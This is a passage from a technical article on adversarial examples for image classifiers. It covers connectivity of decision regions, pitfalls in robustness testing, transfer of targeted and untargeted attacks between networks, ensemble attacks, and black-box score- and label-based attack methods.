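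The procedure also failed on some loops under tighter limits. It filled 214 of 218 loops at a quarter of a grey level and 118 of 121 at an eighth. In the remaining loops it could not repair some of the points, which again does not prove that there is a hole.

The method can detect the hole in the control's ring because the hole extends through the whole space, since the other 3,070 inputs make no difference. It cannot detect a hole that is limited in every direction, like the lump in the three-input example, because such a hole does not stop a loop from shrinking. A region can therefore pass the test perfectly while surrounding any number of isolated regions of other classes.

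### Networks too narrow for separate regions

Mathematicians have proved that some networks cannot have disconnected regions, but the conditions exclude most image classifiers. Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, restate a theorem that Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein proved the same year. Every decision region of a network is connected if:

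- the first hidden layer has as many units as there are inputs, and no later layer is wider than the one before it;
- every weight matrix has full rank, so no layer loses more information than its width forces it to;
- the activation function is continuous, always increases, and takes every value from minus infinity to plus infinity.

Working backward from the last hidden layer shows why. Each class occupies a convex set there, which is therefore connected (in one piece). An activation function of this kind has a continuous inverse, so undoing it keeps the set connected. If a full-rank layer is no wider than the one before it, the inputs it maps into a connected set also form a connected set. Repeating these steps for each layer leads back to a connected region of images.

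The argument fails for ReLU because ReLU turns every negative number into 0, so the original number can't be recovered. Beise and colleagues give an example of a network with two inputs and two ReLU units in each hidden layer, in which one class has two separate regions. The argument also fails for GELU, which can't be inverted because it dips slightly below zero before it rises.

For ReLU, and for any continuous activation that always increases or always decreases, Beise and colleagues proved a weaker result, that every separate piece of a decision region extends to infinity if no layer has more units than there are inputs. Enclosing an area takes at least three straight sides in a plane and d + 1 flat sides in d dimensions, which is more than such a network can form. The theorem doesn't apply to the two-input example above because it has five hidden units, and its source class does have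 an enclosed diamond.

Two pieces of a region can both extend to infinity and still be separate, like the two slabs. Image files also limit pixel values to between 0 and 255, and a limit like this can split a region. Beise and colleagues also constructed a two-unit ReLU network whose region is disconnected inside a square. The construction works for leaky ReLU too, which replaces the flat part of ReLU with a gentle slope. Leaky ReLU does meet the conditions of the first theorem, so pieces that are separate within the allowed range can be joined outside it, through pixel values that no image file can contain.

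The paths and surfaces in the experiments probably stray very little outside the allowed pixel range. A blend of two images always has pixel values between theirs, so only the repairs can push a value out of range. On the three surfaces that Swaminathan and Akgün examined closely, no repair moved a point by more than about a twentieth of a grey level.

Beise and colleagues tested their theorem by training ReLU networks to separate a sphere of points from a larger sphere around it, a task that requires an enclosed region. They used 2, 3, 8 and 20 inputs and trained each design 100 times. No network classified every test point correctly unless its layers were wider than the number of inputs. But on MNIST and two similar collections of small images, networks much narrower than the number of pixels fitted all the training images. Classifying these images does not seem to require enclosed regions.

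Standard ImageNet classifiers are far too wide for either theorem to apply. *Optimization Landscape and Expressivity of Deep CNNs* (Nguyen and Hein, 2017) reports that the widest layer has at least 3 million units in VGG and at least 800,000 in GoogLeNet and ResNet, compared with 150,528 inputs. All five networks in the 2016 study belong to these families. The theorems therefore don't settle whether these networks' regions are connected, because a wide network can have either connected or separate regions.

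### Islands that no search has reached

A path shows only that its two endpoints are connected, and only to the accuracy of the check. For piecewise-linear networks such as VGG-19, Sotoudeh and Thakur's ExactLine could establish that the label never changes between sampled points. This would be slow on a large network, with about ten segments per path, but it would prove that the two endpoints are connected.

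Proving that two patches are separate is much harder. It requires ruling out every possible path, for example by showing that a surface on which another class scores highest completely encloses one of the patches. A failed search for a path does not prove separation, because a longer search or a different starting path might have found one.

The searches also began in places that images or attacks reach easily, so they would miss an island of a class that contains no dataset image and where attacks rarely end. Such an island can be as simple as the enclosed diamond in the two-input example. None of these studies took two patches from a map like the one of the anemone fish and searched for a path between them. The closest test used perturbed noise images, which start far from any photograph but were still connected to real members of the class in CaffeNet.

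The paths are further evidence that many of the cells in Fort's estimate belong to the same region, but they don't put an upper limit on the number of small, separate regions.

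## Consequences for robustness tests and for transfer between models

A robustness test has to find a wrong label within the allowed perturbation if there is one, even if that label's region is separate from others. Because labels appear and disappear along a line as the perturbation grows, a failed attack at one perturbation size is weak evidence about smaller sizes. Regions also differ between networks, so an attack that reaches a target class on one network often misses it on another.

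### Success at exactly B and at any distance up to B

Suppose a tester moves each of four images along a fixed line. The network mislabels the first between distances 1 and 5 and again beyond 9, the second between 3 and 7, and the third beyond 5. It never mislabels the fourth.

| Distance B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled at exactly B | 25% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
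| Mislabelled at some distance up to B | 25% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The first row rises and then falls, but the second can never fall, because a limit of 8 allows every distance that a limit of 6 allows. The same is true when the attacker may choose any direction, as the definition of robust accuracy allows. Here a single step of length 8 leaves 75% of the images correctly labelled, but robust accuracy at that limit is at most 25%.

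Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) note in *RobustBlack* that computing robust accuracy exactly is generally intractable. In practice, testers run attacks, and each attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. A weak attack therefore makes a network look more robust than it is.

### Searching for the smallest harmful step

Another common measure is the shortest distance along a line at which the label becomes wrong. In the earlier example, the label was wrong from 2 to 5, from 9 to 12 and beyond 19, and a binary search between 0 and 32 returned 19 instead of 2. A binary search between 0 and 16 can't even start, because it needs a wrong label at the far end and the label at 16 is correct. The tester may then conclude that no step up to 16 makes the label wrong.

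Both mistakes overstate robustness. To avoid them, Liu and colleagues tested step sizes at intervals of 0.1. For every image, they found a distance along VGG-16's gradient that fooled both VGG-16 and ResNet-152. The RMS change was below 81 grey levels when they used the gradient itself and below 87 when they used only its signs.

Such a scan is slow. With the sign version, where B is the change to each value, reaching 80 grey levels takes 800 tests per image. A tester can save time by scanning in coarser steps and then running a binary search between the first wrong sample and the correct one before it. This locates the boundary precisely, but it doesn't find any stretch of wrong samples that the coarse scan skipped.

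If the samples are h apart, the scan misses a randomly placed misclassified stretch of width w, where w is less than h, with probability 1 − w/h. At a spacing of 0.1, it misses a stretch 0.03 wide 70% of the time. ExactLine avoids this on piecewise-linear networks by finding every breakpoint along the line. A limit on the slope would also work. If the correct label's margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, a sample with margin m guarantees the label for a distance of m/L on either side. With a margin of 2 and an L of 4, the scan can skip the next 0.5 without missing an error. But a useful value of L is hard to obtain for a large network, and even a perfect search of one line doesn't test any other direction.

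### What a robustness test needs

A sound test takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. One-step tests can be badly wrong. After catastrophic overfitting, for example, some networks scored 95% under FGSM and almost nothing under PGD. Zhao and colleagues warn against limiting the number of steps without checking that the attack has converged, and note that other researchers defeated several advanced defences just by running more steps.

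The attack should keep the best point it has visited, because it may pass through a region of the target class and end outside it. It also needs to start from several points, because a search can stall at a local maximum. It needs to try several target classes too, because an untargeted search can miss a wrong label that a targeted search would find.

Finally, the tester should repeat the attack with larger limits on perturbation size. The success rate should never fall as the limit grows, and with no limit it should reach 100%, because the attacker could replace the picture with one of another class. If the rate falls, the attack is missing perturbations it found at a smaller limit. Counting those earlier successes at the larger limit corrects the rate but hides the fall, so the tester should look at the uncorrected results first.

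*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fail this check. One of its targeted attacks, FAP, succeeded on 94% of images against a ResNet-50 with a limit of 4 grey levels, but on only 73% with a limit of 16. The attack ran for 10 steps with the step length set to a quarter of the limit, so its steps were four times as long at 16 as at 4, which may be why it succeeded less often.

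AutoAttack, the standard test, meets most of these requirements by combining four attacks:

- APGD with cross-entropy loss, untargeted.
- APGD aimed at each of nine wrong classes in turn. Its loss divides a difference between logits by another such difference, so multiplying all the logits by a constant does not weaken it.
- FAB, which treats nearby boundaries as flat and looks for the shortest perturbation that crosses one, again for nine classes.
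- Square, the gradient-free attack.

AutoAttack counts an image as correctly labelled only if none of its four attacks changes the label. Its APGD attacks start with long steps, shorten them when progress stalls, and continue from the best point so far. Choosing the nine target classes by estimated distance, as MALT does, reduces the compute needed. AutoAttack tests one perturbation limit at a time, so the tester has to run it separately at each limit to compare them.

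Recent advice focuses on attacks that transfer between networks. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) recommend using up-to-date pretrained networks, reporting how much computation the attacks use, and saving altered images as ordinary image files before testing them. Saving rounds the pixel values, which can move an image out of a narrow patch. Wang, Zheng and colleagues recommend limiting changes to 4 grey levels in the main test and using only images that every network labels correctly before they are altered.

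### Why mistakes transfer more easily than targets

The gradients of two networks at the same image can be nearly perpendicular. In the 2016 study, the average cosine between them ranged from 0.01 to 0.04 across pairs of networks, which corresponds to angles of about 88° to 89°. The highest average was for ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, which share a design.

Yet untargeted fast gradient steps transferred well. After a step computed on one network, the other four correctly labelled only 7% to 25% of the images, far fewer than after random noise of the same size. A rough calculation shows how this can happen even when the networks' gradients are nearly orthogonal. With a cosine of 0.02, a perturbation with an RMS change of 23.5 grey levels has a component of about 0.47 grey levels RMS along the other network's gradient. That is several times the length of DeepFool's typical first step to the nearest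 estimated boundary on more recent ImageNet classifiers, so even this small component may be enough to cross some boundary. The calculation gives only a sense of scale, because it treats the networks as linear far beyond the range where that is accurate.

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured the distance between two networks' boundaries on MNIST. Along an adversarial direction, the first network's label changed at an average L2 distance of 1.64, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The second network's boundary was on average 0.32 away from the first, or 0.63 away if the second network was adversarially trained. Moving somewhat past the first boundary was therefore usually enough to cross both.

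They also counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations could fool one network, and how many of those also fooled a second. An average of 25 out of 44 transferred between two fully connected networks, but only about 2 out of 15 did between two convolutional networks. A network can therefore have many successful directions that another network doesn't share.

A larger perturbation does not help in the same way when the attacker wants a particular label, because it can carry the image out of the target class's region. Liu and colleagues tested the images from their iterative targeted attacks on other networks, which gave the target label to 0% to 4% of them. Raising the RMS change from about 23 to about 31 grey levels left the rate at 0% to 5%. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), one team likewise reported target-label rates close to zero when it attacked one network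 and tested the images on another.

Different networks' mistakes do overlap to some extent. Liu and colleagues iteratively altered images to fool VGG-16. When two of the 2016 networks both mislabelled one of these images, they gave it the same wrong label 12% to 40% of the time. With 999 wrong labels available, that is far more often than chance, but not often enough for a chosen target label to transfer reliably.

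### Attacking several networks together

Liu and colleagues got much better results by attacking four networks at once and testing the fifth. They lowered the cross-entropy loss of the average target probability:

−log( ¼ · Σ pₜ⁽ⁱ⁾(x) ), summed over the four networks

The fifth network, which was not used in the attack, gave the target label to 38% to 46% of the images when it was a ResNet, 24% when it was VGG-16, and 11% when it was GoogLeNet. The perturbations had an RMS size of about 30 grey levels. Their larger size can't explain the improvement, since perturbations of that size made on a single network transferred at most 5% of the time. When the fifth network was a ResNet, the four attacked networks included two other ResNets, so 11% and 24% are better estimates for a network whose design is not among those attacked.

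Even the attacked networks did not always give the target label, with rates ranging from 63% to 99%. This can happen because the loss depends only on the average probability the networks give the target. If three networks are certain of the target and the fourth gives it zero probability, the loss is just −log 0.75, or about 0.29.

Attacking several networks improves transfer because it rules out regions that only one of them has. Suppose an attacker has 100 perturbations that reach the target on network A. Three would work on almost any network, and the other 97 each have a 1% chance of working on any other. About four of the 100 then reach the target on network B, and three of those four also work on network C. Requiring success on both A and B therefore raises the chance of fooling C from about 4% to about 75%. Regions in real networks don't divide so neatly into shared and unshared, but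 the same selection takes place. The hole in VGG-16's map is an untargeted example of a region that the other networks lack.

One of Liu and colleagues' plots shows how different networks' regions for a target label overlap. The plane runs through the anemone fish photograph and a targeted image made by attacking every network except ResNet-101. The target regions of the four attacked networks largely coincide, partly because the researchers chose a plane through a point that the attack had found by searching for one that worked on all four. ResNet-101's region is more informative because the attack did not use that network. It overlaps the others but is much smaller, so a perturbation could work on all four and still fail on ResNet-101.

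### Changing the loss and the updates

Attacks designed for transfer often use momentum, where each step follows a running sum of all the gradients so far. Li, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, found that because the cross-entropy gradient fades during the attack, old gradients come to dominate the sum and successive steps become nearly identical. They called this "noise curing". Rescaling each gradient to the same length doesn't solve it, because by the twentieth step the new gradient is only one of twenty in the sum.

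One targeted attack replaces cross-entropy with a distance whose gradient grows as the image approaches the target, so that recent gradients count for more. It also adds a term that pushes the image away from its original class, because images that failed to transfer often kept their original label. When images were made by attacking five networks and tested on a sixth, these changes raised the average targeted success rate from 29.1% to 38.0%, with most of the gain coming from the new distance.

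Those attacks ran for only 20 steps. Zhao and colleagues ran the same losses for longer, using a ResNet-50 to attack a DenseNet-121 with a limit of 16 grey levels. The table shows how often the DenseNet gave the target label.

| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| Li, Deng and colleagues' loss | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
| Logit loss | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |

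With several source networks, Li, Deng and colleagues' loss did better than cross-entropy after 20 steps (56.8% against 51.6%) but worse after 100 (84.4% against 87.7%). So its advantage in that setting came from stopping early. Zhao and colleagues think that the growing gradient makes the attack overshoot.

The logit loss also transferred better than Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, although it uses only the target class's logit. One possible reason is that the classes whose logits a margin loss lowers on the source network are not the ones that compete with the target class on another network.

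More steps alone were not enough, and the attacks also resized and padded the image at random before each gradient calculation. Zhao and colleagues found that momentum made little difference without the resizing and padding. A perturbation that has to work on many resized copies probably can't depend on a small region particular to the source network.

The success rate still depended heavily on the target class. With the logit loss, it fell from 83.8% for the class that ranked second on the original image to 52.8% for the class that ranked last. With cross-entropy, it fell from 89.9% to 25.1%, so someone testing only easy targets would have wrongly concluded that cross-entropy was the better loss.

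### Targeted transfer on current networks

Wang, Ge and colleagues made a wider comparison in their benchmark. They used a ResNet-50 to make targeted images with a limit of 16 grey levels and 300 steps, then tested the images on other networks, including the transformers ViT and Swin.

| Method | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit loss | 22.8% | 2.4% | 10.5% | 0.1% |
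| Clean Feature Mixup | 54.2% | 21.6% | 46.0% | 0.2% |
| Everywhere Attack | 64.2% | 23.0% | 54.7% | 0.2% |
| L2T | 80.5% | 41.5% | 84.3% | 0.2% |

The logit loss does worse in this benchmark than in Zhao and colleagues' tests, at least partly because the benchmark evaluates each method separately, without the random resizing. The better methods all vary what the source network processes. Clean Feature Mixup blends in features from other images inside the network, Everywhere Attack pushes many parts of the image toward the target class at once, and L2T transforms the image before each gradient calculation.

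None of the four had much success against the adversarially trained network. The benchmark lists a 45.2% success rate against it for another method, OPS, but this is probably an error. OPS scored only 13% to 27% on most of the undefended networks, and 45% is close to the rates for untargeted attacks on the same defence.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues found much lower rates of targeted transfer from a ResNet-50 to three newer designs. Plain PGD never produced the target label. The best method, again OPS, averaged 11.7% with a limit of 16 grey levels and 0.3% with a limit of 4. Their attacks ran for only 10 steps, which Zhao and colleagues consider too few for targeted transfer, so more steps would probably give higher rates. But 4 grey levels is the usual limit for ImageNet robustness tests, and these results are not evidence that targeted labels transfer well from one ordinary network at that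 limit.

Untargeted attacks can transfer much better when the source network has been adversarially trained. With a limit of 16 grey levels, Wang, Zheng and colleagues' PGD perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary networks 6.2% of the time on average, compared with 78.5% for those from an adversarially trained Swin-B. Perturbations made on robust networks tend to contain visible features of other classes, and other networks are likely to respond to those features too.

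*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarially trained networks resist images made on ordinary networks but are more easily fooled by images made on each other. In Djilani and colleagues' tests, one transfer attack's success rate fell from 87.39% on an ordinary network to 2.17% on a network with a defence from 2020. Making the images on robust networks raised success rates by an average of 6.49 percentage points across attacks and targets.

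Attacks made on a more robust source model do not necessarily transfer better. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by accuracy under AutoAttack and used one from each tenth of the ranking as a source. The correlation between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack, but ten sources are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

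### Attacks that see only scores or labels

An attacker can also send altered images to the network and study its outputs. The network returns the probability of every class in a score-based attack, but only the top label in a label-based attack. The attacker cannot compute a gradient in either case, so many of these attacks estimate one by adding random patterns to an image and recording how the output changes.

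A targeted attack that uses only labels can't tell which direction leads to the target class near the original image, because every altered copy there gets a label other than the target. Such an attack can start from a picture of the target class and use binary search along the line back to the original until it finds a boundary of the target region. Near that boundary, some altered copies get the target label and others don't, so comparing them gives a direction. If the class appears on several intervals of the line, the search may find a boundary far from the one closest to the original.

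Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GSBA^K*, use the scores to find a better starting point. For each random pattern z, the attack measures the change in the target's probability:

w = Pₜ(x + z) − Pₜ(x)

The attack estimates a direction by adding the patterns that raise the target class's probability and subtracting those that lower it. It moves a fixed distance in that direction and repeats both steps until it enters the target region. It often enters much farther from the original image than necessary, so it must then shorten the perturbation without losing the target label.

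A targeted attack has to reach a narrow region. One accurate gradient at the entry point is enough to calculate the nearest point on the region's boundary only if that boundary is flat. Where it curves, the calculated point can lie outside the region. Reza and colleagues therefore search along a semicircle, a method they took from an earlier label-based attack. Its diameter runs from the original image to the current boundary point. If the diameter has length R, a point on the semicircle at an angle θ from it, measured at the original image, is only R cos θ from the original. For R = 10 and θ = 30°, this distance is 8.66.

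The semicircle lies in the plane that contains this line and the estimated gradient. The attack looks for the point where the semicircle leaves the target region. This is the nearest boundary point if the boundary is flat and the gradient estimate is accurate. On a curved boundary, the point is usually just closer than the previous one, so the attack estimates the gradient again there and draws a smaller semicircle.
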